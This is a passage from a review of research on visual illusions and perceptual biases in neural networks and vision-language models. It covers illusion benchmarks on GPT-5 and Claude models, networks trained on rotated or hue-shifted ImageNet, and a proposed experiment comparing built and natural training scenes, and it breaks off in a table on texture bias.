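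In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) also tested 52 people and asked two separate questions, such as which circle is bigger and which appears bigger. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both correctly 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people. On altered versions of the figures it had got right, GPT-4o answered both correctly only 14.3% of the time, while people scored 100%. It usually said that the larger circle appeared larger but was really the same size as the other.

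Removing the inducers from the altered figures raised GPT-4o's score to 52.4%, which suggests that the familiar pattern had caused many of its mistakes. Claude 3.5 improved only from zero to 11.8%. It still labeled plainly different shapes as the same without the familiar pattern, so memory can't fully explain its errors. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the model may be poor at interpreting unusual abstract drawings.

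An average over original and altered figures can hide a model's bias toward the textbook answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 396 code-drawn images of six illusions, half of them altered to reverse the correct answer. The models averaged 50.87%, about what guessing would give, but they scored 23.74% on the altered images and so about 78% on the originals. All five could name every illusion and give its textbook answer. The image encoders may not be at fault. In a related task, counting the legs of animals with one leg too many, a simple decoder recovered the right information from the encoders 95% of the time.

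### GPT-5 and fourteen others

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used these controls most thoroughly, in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* They drew 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation, altered each one by ten different amounts, and made matching versions without the inducers. For every image, they asked a question and its opposite, such as whether two lines are the same length and whether they are different. A model had to answer both correctly to score, so random guessing would score 25%. Pairing the questions was necessary because Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, gave the same reply to both nearly half the time.

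| Model | Original figure | Altered figure | Original, no inducers | Altered, no inducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46.2% | 47.4% | 55.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

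GPT-5 noticed about half of the alterations when the inducers were absent and almost none when they were present. To compare models, Sun and colleagues divide the change in accuracy on illusion figures by the change on the matching controls:

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}}|}{|A_{\text{original, no inducers}} - A_{\text{altered, no inducers}}|}$$

For GPT-5, R is 87.3/44.3, or 1.97, and a value well above 1 is interpreted as memory overriding vision. Low values are harder to interpret because the formula ignores the direction of the change. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-3B have nearly the same R, 0.12 and 0.13, though GPT-5-Nano did slightly better on altered figures and Qwen2.5-VL-3B did worse.

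Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most interesting exception. When shown equal circles in an Ebbinghaus figure, it never called them the same size, but it did so 64% of the time when the surrounding circles were removed. It answered correctly on 96% of the altered figures. A model that saw the illusion as people do would get roughly these results. However, Haiku was asked only whether the circles matched, not which was larger, so it may have seen either the human illusion or its reverse.

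Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, scored 100% on original Müller-Lyer figures and 99% on altered ones. But it scored only 32% on the same unequal lines without fins and zero on altered Ebbinghaus figures, so its high Müller-Lyer scores weren't simply due to being good at comparing lengths.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by the image. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy on altered figures rose from 2% to 66%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 98% to 14%. The researchers describe this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. But accurate visual analysis should also have given the right answer on the originals, and GPT-5 still judged equal targets to be equal every time in figures without inducers. Either the inducers distort GPT-5's judgement when it doesn't rely on memory, or the instruction led it to reject the textbook answer.

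The last control shows only the inducers. Nine of the 15 models, including GPT-5 and both Gemini models, always answered that the two Müller-Lyer lines were equal when the image contained fins and no lines. For Ebbinghaus figures without the central circles, only GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini always gave the textbook answer, and 11 models never did. Sun and colleagues call this pure hallucination, but the prompt allowed only yes or no as a final answer, and comparing the gaps between the fins may have been a reasonable way to answer. GPT-5-Nano scored 100% with the lines missing and only 45% with them present, which is hard to explain as a memorised answer. The altered figures are therefore better evidence of recall than this control. Models also invent visual details outside illusion tests. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports a Stanford study in which leading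 models did so in over 60% of cases when there was no image.

### What is longer and what looks longer

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (November 2026) tests whether newer models' answers follow the inducers. It uses 300 new drawings of 25 illusions, each in three versions: normal, with the inducers reversed, and without inducers. In the Müller-Lyer figure, reversal swaps the fins, so the other line should look longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"), gave 460,800 answers to questions at eight levels of instruction. The levels ranged from a false statement about the figure to the true answer, with a neutral question and the illusion's name in between.

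When asked which line is *actually* longer, the models gave the illusory answer between 0.4% and 13% of the time. When asked which line *looks* longer, they gave it much more often, in 71% to 89% of answers even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. That prompt continued "Even so, which line looks longer?", which encourages the model to choose a line. A better measure is therefore how often the model chose the side that looks longer to humans, counting only answers that chose a line. Sonnet with thinking chose that side in 85% of these answers. Haiku without thinking did so in close to 50%, the rate that a fixed preference for "top" or "left" would give.

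When Sonnet was told that the wrong line was slightly longer, it mostly agreed if the figure had no inducers but went against the statement if they were present. With thinking, its answers followed the inducers in 16 of the 25 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, but not the Ponzo figure. The Ponzo result makes the earlier success with perspective illusions weaker evidence that models generally learn to read converging lines as depth.

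For other figures, recognizing the illusion was enough for the models to report its effect. The Ouchi pattern is a black-and-white design whose centre appears to drift. When it was redrawn so that people see no movement or shimmering, the models still reported one or the other in at least 94% of answers. They also often reported a triangle in a Kanizsa figure whose parts had been turned so that they no longer suggested one.

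Reversing the inducers shows that a model didn't just memorise the answer "the top line looks longer", but the model could still have memorised the rule that shafts with outward fins look longer and applied it to whichever line has those fins. The study acknowledges that its models may have learned how people describe such figures. The correct factual answers also don't prove that the models measured anything. The models could detect a real 10% difference in length or size, but only the drawings without inducers contained one. The targets in the illusion figures were always equal, so the textbook answer that they are equal was always right.

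### Captions instead of corridors

The bias in the altered-figure tests comes from training data, but it differs from the bias that the carpentered world hypothesis describes. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, point out that nearly all illusion pictures online are genuine rather than altered look-alikes, and have captions explaining the trick. In such data, resemblance to an Ebbinghaus figure reliably predicts that the central circles are equal. This resemblance is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but fails elsewhere. A model can learn it without any expectation about size or distance.

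Wang and Wang gave Gemini models tools for drawing on images. In the Hering illusion, straight lines look bowed against a fan of radiating lines, but in some of the altered versions the lines were actually curved. The model would draw a straight reference line in the right place, and the target visibly curved away from it, but the model often still answered that the target was straight. Poor placement of the line can't easily explain this error. Wang and Wang's own explanation is still a hypothesis, since they didn't retrain a model on altered figures.

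Researchers could separate the two kinds of bias by changing the training data. If they removed every page about illusions but kept the photographs of rooms and streets, a memorised answer should disappear and a learned expectation about depth should remain. Removing the photographs and keeping the pages should have the opposite effect. Memorised answers could also hide the effect of the training environment. A model trained on city photographs and one trained on country photographs might learn different expectations about converging lines, yet give identical answers about the Ponzo figure because both training sets included the same encyclopedia entry.

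Some of the models' human-like answers probably come from training on ordinary pictures. The computer engineer Dimitris Papailiopoulos put a blue filter over his own photograph of sashimi. People still see the sashimi as pink, and GPT-4V also called it pink. Scientific American reports that the image had never been online, so the model couldn't have memorised its caption. It may have corrected for the filter, as people do, or just given sashimi's usual colour. Papailiopoulos says that this was not a scientific study.

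### New figures, in small steps

A famous illusion is a poor test for any network that may have trained on it, and networks trained on images and captions from the web are especially likely to have done so. Using less famous pictures only partly solves this problem. Zhao and colleagues assembled 650 photographs of real-world illusions to reduce the role of memory, and the best models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored 61% and 59%. But the team found the photographs by searching the web for optical illusions, so the photographs could also be in a model's training data.

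Parametric figures are safer. A program draws them from adjustable numbers, such as the length of the shaft and the angle of the fins, and can produce as many new ones as an experimenter needs. New drawings alone are not enough, because GPT-5 gave its textbook answer even for figures that Sun and colleagues had drawn themselves. Experimenters also need to test the figures on people. Shinozaki and colleagues had to drop a Ponzo figure they had drawn because only 28.9% of their participants saw one line as longer.

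The most informative test would vary the real difference in small steps, as experimenters do when they measure a point of subjective equality. The fins-out shaft could start at 70% of the length of the fins-in shaft and grow to 130%, with the experimenter asking the model at each step which is longer. A model that measures correctly should change its answer at 100%. One with a human-like illusion should change it earlier, perhaps at 80%, and one that only repeats the textbook answer should keep saying the shafts are equal. A model that applies a memorized rule about fins might always choose the fins-out shaft, even at 70%. To reproduce the human result from memory, a model would need both the direction of the illusion and its size for that particular drawing, which a caption is unlikely to supply.

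## Networks trained in altered environments

Researchers have rotated the images in ImageNet by 45 degrees, so that walls and horizons appear diagonal, and trained new networks on them. They kept the objects, labels, architecture and learning procedure the same.

The best-controlled of these experiments changed how finely networks distinguish orientations and colours. Experiments on misjudged lengths are fewer and weaker. Nobody seems to have trained one set of networks on built scenes and another on natural scenes, then shown both sets the Müller-Lyer figure.

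### ImageNet at an angle

The work began with a correlation reported by Henderson and Serences (2019) in *Orientation representations in convolutional neural networks are more discriminable around the cardinal axes*. They showed gratings to two networks already trained on ImageNet and found that, in the middle and late layers, a one-degree change of orientation altered the activations most near horizontal and vertical. Since nobody had built this bias into the networks, they concluded that experience with natural images could produce it by itself. This conclusion was premature, because an architecture that works on a square grid of pixels might favour the grid's own directions even if nobody intended it to.

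In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, Henderson and Serences (2021) trained twelve copies of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. They trained four copies on upright ImageNet photographs, four on photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees and four on photographs rotated by 45 degrees.

A rotated photograph still has a square frame, which adds horizontal and vertical edges to every image. To remove these edges, Henderson and Serences put a soft circular mask over all the photographs, including the upright ones. In an image 224 pixels wide, the mask kept everything within 50 pixels of the centre, faded the next 50 pixels and replaced the rest with grey. They then measured the edges in each training set and confirmed that the most common orientations had moved with the rotation.

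The test images had to have a known orientation and no recognisable objects. To make each one, the researchers took an ImageNet photograph, rotated it by a random angle and filtered it to keep only edges within a narrow band of orientations. They also scrambled the positions of the light and dark parts, which left a streaky grey texture unlike any training photograph. They made 48 images at each of 180 orientations, one degree apart, and repeated the process with four different samples of photographs.

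For each layer, they estimated the Fisher information about orientation. If $f_i(\theta)$ is the average response of unit i to orientation θ, and $v_i(\theta)$ is the variance of its responses across different images at that orientation, then

$$I(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{v_i(\theta)}$$

Suppose a unit's average response rises from 10 to 12 over 4 degrees, so its slope is 0.5 per degree, and its variance is 4. The unit contributes 0.5²/4, or about 0.06, to the sum. It contributes nothing at the orientation it responds to most strongly, because its slope there is zero. The sum ignores correlations between units, but a version that included them gave a similar pattern.

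In the middle and deep layers, the information peaked near the orientations that were most common in training. The peaks were close to horizontal and vertical in the upright networks and shifted by the expected amount in both rotated groups. Individual units' preferred orientations also shifted. The rotated biases were about as strong as the upright one, so aligning the training environment with the pixel grid gave no obvious advantage.

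Untrained copies of the network had a weak cardinal bias (a preference for horizontal and vertical) in their deep layers, perhaps because the pixels, filters and pooling regions are all square. Henderson and Serences also tested a pretrained VGG-16, and the bias in its deepest layer was more than five times as strong. Most of this architecture's cardinal bias is therefore environment-specific, and it persists on textures that the network never saw in training.

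The results fit the theory of efficient coding less well in detail. The theory predicts that Fisher information is highest exactly at the most common orientation. In the deep layers, it instead peaked about 5 degrees to either side and dipped in between. The dip occurred because many units were narrowly tuned to the most common orientation, where their response curves were flat. Henderson and Serences suggest that naming objects may depend more on detecting common orientations than on measuring them precisely.

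The bias was already pronounced after 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, was generally largest at around 100,000, and then declined. This is roughly what the gradient-descent account predicts.

The networks were poor classifiers, though, with the right label among their top five guesses only about 60% of the time. Henderson and Serences attribute this partly to leaving out the usual random flips and rescaling. The mask probably also lowered accuracy, since it left only about 16% of each picture's area untouched. The ready-made VGG-16, which was trained normally, showed a similar cardinal bias, so poor training can't be the whole cause. But there was no equally accurate network trained on the rotated photographs, and such a network might show a weaker bias if the bias shrinks with training.

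### The bias that didn't rotate

Benjamin and colleagues trained some networks in the standard way and others on ImageNet images rotated by 45 degrees. Compared with the standard networks, those trained on rotated images were more sensitive at the diagonals and less sensitive at horizontal and vertical. However, the pattern did not simply turn by 45 degrees, because these networks kept some of the extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical.

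They traced this remainder partly to pooling, which condenses a small square of activations into one number. In AlexNet, neighbouring squares overlap. With squares three units wide that start two units apart, every second row and column falls into two squares and so counts twice. A horizontal or vertical line can lie entirely in a row or column that counts twice, whereas a diagonal line always crosses some that count twice and some that count once. Tilting a line slightly away from horizontal or vertical therefore changes the pooled activations in a way that tilting it away from a diagonal does not.

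| | Henderson and Serences | Benjamin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks retrained | Four copies of VGG-16 per rotation | Single copies of convolutional networks |
| Picture frame | Hidden by a circular mask | No mask described |
| Random crops and flips | None | Both |
| Test images | Filtered, scrambled photographs | Soft-edged patches of stripes |
| Measure | Squared slope divided by variance | Squared slope only |
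| Result of a 45-degree rotation | Peaks moved to near the diagonals | Peaks moved partly, some cardinal sensitivity stayed |

Pooling is one likely reason for the different results, since the pooling squares in VGG-16 do not overlap. The mask is another, because without it the borders of every training image stay horizontal and vertical when the scene inside is rotated. The measures might also matter, because dividing by the variance gives less weight to units whose responses vary a lot between images. Neither team changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

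The random flips are probably not responsible. Flipping a picture rotated by 45 degrees leaves its most common orientations unchanged, because the two diagonals are mirror images of each other. Flips would have changed the most common orientations if the rotation had been 22.5 degrees, because the mirror image of an edge that leans left leans right.

A 45-degree rotation also allows a rough separation of what the network learned from what was built in. Let C be a network's sensitivity at the cardinal orientations minus its sensitivity at the diagonals. If the environment contributes e and the architecture contributes a, and the two simply add, then

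$$C_{\text{upright}} = a + e, \qquad C_{\text{rotated}} = a - e$$

For example, if C is 0.30 in the upright network and −0.20 in the rotated one, the environment contributes 0.25 and the architecture 0.05. The architecture's contribution would be close to zero for Henderson and Serences's networks and clearly positive for Benjamin and colleagues'. However, the two contributions may not simply add. The architectures that Benjamin and colleagues first tested showed no cardinal preference before training, so a built-in bias may appear only once training has given the filters some structure, in which case an untrained control would miss it.

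Benjamin and colleagues tested colour because a square pixel grid has no preferred hue. They shifted the hue of every pixel in ImageNet by 90 degrees around the colour wheel, which turns reds into yellowish greens, and trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on the result. They then showed it plain coloured images and measured how much its activations changed with small changes of hue. A network trained on the original photographs was most sensitive to the hues that were most common in them, and in the network trained on the shifted images this pattern moved with the shift. They trained only one network on each version, but the result is good evidence that the photographs, rather than the grid, determine the pattern.

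### Finer marks on the ruler

The rotation and hue experiments measured only sensitivity, or how finely networks distinguish orientations and colours. They didn't require a judgement that could be wrong, so they don't show whether networks misjudge either one. A network could be more sensitive to some orientations or colours without misjudging them, just as extra marks between 9 and 11 centimetres on a ruler make small differences easier to read without making a 10-centimetre line look like 11. Even if uneven sensitivity distorted a network's activations, a readout trained on a balanced set of oriented patterns could learn to correct the distortion.

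*Visual Search Asymmetry* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared a model's visual search with people's. People find a curved line among straight ones faster than a straight line among curved ones, and several other searches show a similar asymmetry. The model is built from VGG-16 and has blurred peripheral vision, like the human eye's. It compares the target with the search picture, moves its gaze to the best match and repeats this until it lands on the target. In five of six classic experiments, the version that was easier for people was also easier for the model, although it had been trained only to name the objects in ImageNet.

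They then trained the model from scratch on versions of ImageNet that removed or reversed regularities of natural images. The asymmetries disappeared or changed, and rotating the photographs by 90 degrees could reverse an asymmetry. One of the six experiments suggests why rotation might matter. People find patches shaded from top to bottom more easily than patches shaded from left to right. Outdoor light mostly comes from above, but in the rotated photographs it comes from the side.

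The training environment affected the model's output on simple patterns that the model had never seen. However, the difference was in speed, and taking longer to find a straight line does not mean the model misjudged it.

*Significance of Natural Scene Statistics in Understanding the Anisotropies of Perceptual Filling-in* (2016) changed the training images for a model of how the brain fills in the eye's blind spot. When the model was trained on a mostly vertical natural image combined with a copy turned by 90 degrees, vertical and horizontal orientations became equally common, and the model filled in both equally well. Its filling-in, which is at least a kind of interpretation, followed the statistics of the training images, though this model was not a classifier either.

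### An error that depended on the scenes

The nearest precedent for a misjudgement that changes with the training environment comes from brightness. Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained 50 small networks to estimate how much light a surface reflects. The light that arrives from a surface is

$$S = R \times I$$

where R is the fraction of light that the surface reflects and I is the strength of the illumination. A network received only S, so a grey patch could be pale paper in shade or dark paper in the sun. If S is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, R could be anything from 0.7 to 1, and the network had to use the surroundings to choose.

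The training scenes were heaps of overlapping disks in random greys, under uneven lighting. The networks' typical error was 0.17 on 10,000 new scenes of this kind. Corney and Lotto then showed the networks a patch with a brightness of 0.5 on plain backgrounds. The networks overestimated its reflectance by 0.36 on the darkest background and underestimated it by 0.17 on the lightest. People also see a grey patch as lighter on a dark background, and the dark background has the larger effect on them too.

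The networks showed White's illusion, which has grey bars among stripes, only if their training included scenes with depth, not just flat ones. In the scenes with depth, a second layer of disks with gaps in it lay in front of the first under separate lighting, like branches in front of a wall.

This is fully an environment-specific perceptual bias, because changing the training scenes produced a measurable error on an unfamiliar figure. Measuring it required no separate readout, since the networks had learned to estimate reflectance. But these were small networks in an artificial world, and they were trained directly to estimate the quantity they later misjudged. A classifier trained to label objects such as buses gets no such direct training on lightness or length.

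### Thirty networks and a corner

In 2013, Zeman and colleagues pointed out that their line drawings could not test Gregory's theory of corners, because that would require training on images of three-dimensional scenes. Anton Mamaev and Ivan Gorbunov trained networks on such images in *Spatial Simulation of the Müller-Lyer Illusion Genesis with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022). They used a video game engine to draw 500 pictures of plain box-shaped rooms and buildings, seen from inside or outside. Each picture was centred on a vertical edge between 2.1 and 4.2 units high, and the camera's distance and angle varied at random.

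Mamaev and Gorbunov trained thirty small convolutional networks to estimate the height of the edge, then showed them Müller-Lyer figures and recorded their estimates. This is simpler than attaching a decoder to a classifier, since the networks already have an output for length. Mamaev and Gorbunov call the fins-out figure "in".

On average, the networks estimated the fins-out line as 0.080 units longer than the fins-in line. Their average estimate was about 3.17, so the illusion was 2.5%, far below the roughly 20% that Segall and colleagues found in American undergraduates.

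The networks were not very accurate on new corners. On 100 validation images, their average error was −0.181, more than twice the size of the illusion. Most of this was a shared tendency to underestimate, which would cancel out when comparing two figures. The errors also varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.083, so the errors on two unrelated images would typically differ by about 0.083 × √2, or 0.12. A difference of 0.080 between one fins-out drawing and one fins-in drawing is therefore no bigger than the networks' ordinary variation in error.

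The networks seem to have a human-like tendency, and the consistent direction of the results makes this more convincing. Mamaev and Gorbunov used six pairs of figures, including several with shapes other than fins, and all 30 networks gave the human-like answer for every pair. If the networks had been responding to accidental features of the drawings, six independent pairs would all favor the human-like answer only once in 64 times.

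It is much less clear that the networks learned it from corners. The largest differences came from lines that ended in circles or squares, which look nothing like the corner of a room. Mamaev and Gorbunov call this surprising and suggest that the filters of a convolutional network, like the receptive fields of neurons, might blend a line with the shapes at its ends. Depth perception could then be an additional cause or not a cause. More simply, the networks may have partly estimated the height of the whole figure, which is greater when the shapes stick out beyond the line.

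The effect of fin angle raises another doubt. Biscione and colleagues note that sharper fins should give people a stronger illusion, but the networks showed a stronger illusion for wide fins, possibly because these looked more like the training images.

The training scenes may not have contained the regularity on which Gregory's theory depends, that inside corners tend to be farther away than outside ones. The published script that generated the pictures uses a single range of camera distances, from 0 to 5, for both inside and outside views. A network could learn from such pictures how the slope of the roofline changes with distance, but they would provide little basis for learning that outward-pointing fins indicate greater distance.

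All 30 networks trained on the same 500 pictures. The study included no untrained copies and no networks trained to estimate tree heights, so it shows that the bias recurs across random seeds but does not show where it comes from. The same network design might have made the same errors if trained on trunks and boulders.

### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

Researchers can control an animal's surroundings almost as strictly as a network's, and some have shown animals and networks the same views. Newborn chicks suit this work because they can see and walk soon after hatching. In Justin Wood's original experiment, each chick hatched in darkness and then lived alone between two display screens. For a week, the only object it saw was a virtual shape turning back and forth through 60 degrees.

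In the second week, the screens showed this shape from various angles beside an unfamiliar shape, and the experimenter recorded which one the chick stayed near. Chicks preferred the familiar shape in 79% of trials when they saw it from the original angle and in 69% from new angles. Guessing would give 50%.

Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, rebuilt the chamber in a game engine. They moved a virtual camera around it at random and trained convolutional networks on 10,000 of the resulting images for each of four rearing conditions. The networks learned without labels, for instance by learning to produce similar activations for altered versions of the same image. Networks trained with the best methods did as well as the chicks on new angles. An ImageNet network trained on millions of images beat the chicks by only 4.9 percentage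 points in the hardest version of the test.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, repeated the comparison with transformers, which have less built-in geometry. The transformers learned by treating images from the same 300 milliseconds as related. Most sizes of transformer performed at least as well as the chicks. Performance improved steadily as the training set grew from no images to 80,000, so the networks' abilities came largely from their views of the chamber.

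The networks had one advantage over the chicks, because the researchers trained a linear readout on labelled images of both shapes to get an answer from them, in some tests using images from 11 of the 12 angles. Nobody told the chicks which shape was which. However, the chicks may have had the advantage of more visual experience, since Lee and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in nearly a million images in its first 24 hours of sight.

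These experiments examined how much experience vision needs, and they measured accuracy. They show that a very narrow environment can support recognition from angles that were never part of it, so a peculiarity of the training images won't necessarily restrict what a network can do. They don't show that chicks or networks from different chambers see a third object differently.

### Raising networks on an infant's view

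Recent experiments change the quality of the images during training but not the scenes they show. Newborns have blurred, washed-out vision that becomes sharper and more colourful as they grow. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) combines decades of measurements of infant and child vision into a schedule for training networks. Early images have little detail, contrast or colour, and all three increase as the network "ages" from birth to 25 years.

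To find out which change mattered, Lu and colleagues trained networks with all seven combinations of developing sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour. They tested the networks on pictures whose shape suggests one object and texture another, and scored how often the networks' choices followed the shape. An ordinary network scored 0.34. Developing sharpness alone raised the score to 0.41, and developing sharpness and colour together raised it to 0.44. Developing contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73, and developing all three raised it to 0.85.

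Each combination had only one network, so small differences, such as 0.41 against 0.44, mean little. The large effect of contrast is more credible because the full schedule also increased reliance on shape in eight other architectures and on three collections of photographs. All the test pictures were sharp and in full colour, so the early limits on the training images affected how the finished network judged pictures without those limits.

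When Lu and colleagues shuffled the same levels of blur, contrast and colour across the training period, the network classified fewer images by shape. Two networks trained on images with the same overall statistics can therefore acquire different biases if the images come in a different order. A theory based only on how common each feature is would not predict this.

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained networks without labels on videos of everyday objects. They changed the images from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp as training progressed, and encouraged the networks to treat neighbouring video frames as views of the same thing. A schedule that used these limits for the first 30% of training, then switched to ordinary images, improved recognition and depth judgements over standard training, including on kinds of images absent from training.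 In one depth test, the networks had to judge which of two objects in a rendered scene was closer.

The depth result is relevant to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which Gregory's theory explains as a by-product of judging depth. Training that improves a network's judgement of depth might therefore also increase the illusion. But neither schedule replaced rooms with woods, so these experiments concern the camera in the training environment more than the place.

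### Designing the missing experiment

There is little sign that anyone has directly compared networks trained on built scenes with networks trained on natural ones. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (October 2026) briefly surveys work on illusions in networks, covering brightness, filled-in surfaces, faces and the answers of multimodal models, but mentions no such comparison. The experiment shouldn't require much computing power, since Henderson and Serences trained their twelve networks on a graphics card that is now several generations old.

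The basic experiment would use two training sets with the same classes, such as dogs, bicycles and people, in equal numbers. One set would show them in rooms and streets, the other in woods, meadows and dunes. Photographs would be realistic but hard to match, because people in woods wear different clothes and stand farther from the camera. A second pair of sets should therefore use computer-generated scenes with the same objects, cameras and lighting but different surroundings. All the images would need a circular mask, because a rectangular frame would add right angles to every image.

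However, two environments are not enough, because Howe and Purves found that the link between fins-out and longer objects was equally strong with and without buildings. If a network learned the illusion from this link, the built and natural copies would show it equally, as they would if the network's architecture produced it. A third set of generated scenes should reverse the link, with small inside corners close to the camera and large outside corners far away. Like the rotation of ImageNet, this would create statistics that no ordinary environment has.

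Naming objects may not require a network to learn anything about size or distance, so the labels could vary too. Half the networks could learn ordinary names, and the other half could learn labels that depend on physical size, such as "car" and "toy car" for objects that fill the same area of the picture. If only the second half showed the illusion, that would mean networks can learn it from the environment, but not when they are trained only to give ordinary names.

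Each environment would need many networks with different random seeds. Suppose the strength of the illusion varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the true difference between built and natural scenes is 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter would need

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^2 \approx 35$$

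or about 36 networks per environment once rounded up safely. With ten, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly 4 points. It should include a convolutional network without overlapping pooling and a transformer, with untrained copies of both. The untrained copies would also test the suggestion by Jang and Sinha that extensive visual training may drive susceptibility to illusions.

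The experimenter could use the decoders of Biscione and colleagues as the readout. Every network's decoder would train on the same drawings, and an extra decoder would take raw pixels as input to check whether the drawings alone produce an illusion. Ward's matching method would provide a second readout.

The decoders must first measure plain lines accurately. The test figures should be new and vary in contrast, fin angle and, in small steps, shaft length. Some should end in circles. In a human-like result, the decoders would both overestimate the fins-out shaft and underestimate the fins-in shaft, and the effect would be larger for sharper fins.

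### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Built scenes | Natural scenes | Reversed corners | Untrained network | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpentry teaches the illusion | Strong | Weak or none | Reversed | None | None |
| Statistics shared by built and natural scenes teach it | Present | Equally strong | Reversed | None | None |
| The architecture produces it | Present | Equally strong | Equally strong | Present, unless it needs trained filters | None |
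| The decoder's drawings produce it | Present | Equally strong | Equally strong | Present | Present |
| Line drawings are too unfamiliar | Direction varies by seed | Direction varies by seed | Direction varies by seed | Direction varies by seed | None |

The illusion could have more than one source. If it were 12% in the built group, 9% in the natural group and 8% in untrained copies, most of it would come from something other than the training photographs, but buildings would still add 3 percentage points. This is the weaker form of the carpentered world hypothesis, which the cross-cultural data could neither establish nor rule out.

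The circle-ended figures would help explain such a difference. If training on built scenes strengthened the illusion only for figures with fins, the networks would probably have learned something about corners. If it strengthened the illusion equally for figures with circles, a more general change, such as a greater tendency to judge the size of the whole figure, would be more likely.

The same design would work with animals. Experimenters could raise some chicks in chambers displaying virtual boxes and others in chambers displaying virtual pebbles, then give them the test used with the guppies. They could also test networks trained on views from the same chambers. If the illusion depended on the chamber in networks but not in chicks, the chicks would probably have inherited it, and a classifier's illusion would be poor evidence of how the illusion arises in animals.

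## Images that set shape, texture and background against each other

Most of the illusion tests needed a readout, but some other tests need only the classifier's own labels. For example, researchers can show a classifier an image of a cat with an elephant's skin and see whether it labels the image "cat" or "elephant". Such images test the classifier on the task it learned, naming objects, but they are unlike its training photographs.

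### A cat with an elephant's skin

An image contains a cue conflict when two of its cues, such as shape and texture, point to different classes. The standard set of such images comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Robert Geirhos and five co-authors. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles, from 16 everyday classes. They combined these into 1,280 images using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. All four networks in the study had recognised every source picture.

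To score a network, the experimenter groups ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the 16 classes, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". An answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture is discarded, and

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 200 images, giving the shape's class for 30, the texture's class for 70 and some other class for 100. Its shape bias is 30/(30 + 70), or 30%. The other 100 answers, half the total, don't affect the score.

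People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten other participants had instructions to ignore the shape and name the texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias. (Lu and colleagues used the same formula for their networks with developing vision but reported the median across classes, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with these.)

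To test whether the training images were responsible, Geirhos and his co-authors gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture no longer predicted its label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, which makes it less likely that the network had merely learned the quirks of one method.

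A network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time after training on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% of the time after training on the repainted version. Training on ordinary ImageNet evidently does little to make a network learn about whole objects.

The jump from 22% to 81% is good evidence that training images can change this bias, since the architecture and the test stayed the same. The network trained on repainted images had started from ImageNet weights, but that should have helped to preserve the old preference. The result is less useful for our purposes because no real place looks like the repainted images. A network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, preferred texture about as much as one trained on ImageNet. Training on city photographs instead of country ones might make just as little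 difference.

### What engineers do to the photographs

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the part of ImageNet training that causes the preference for texture. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflict images labelled by either shape or texture. One set of images showed large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so a convolutional network can learn to classify by shape if it is trained on shape labels.

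Engineers usually alter training photographs at random, a practice called augmentation. The standard version crops each photograph to a random piece, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and a piece that small may show a dog's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then returned to random crops and added other changes one at a time.

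| Training of ResNet-50, each row adding to the one above | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
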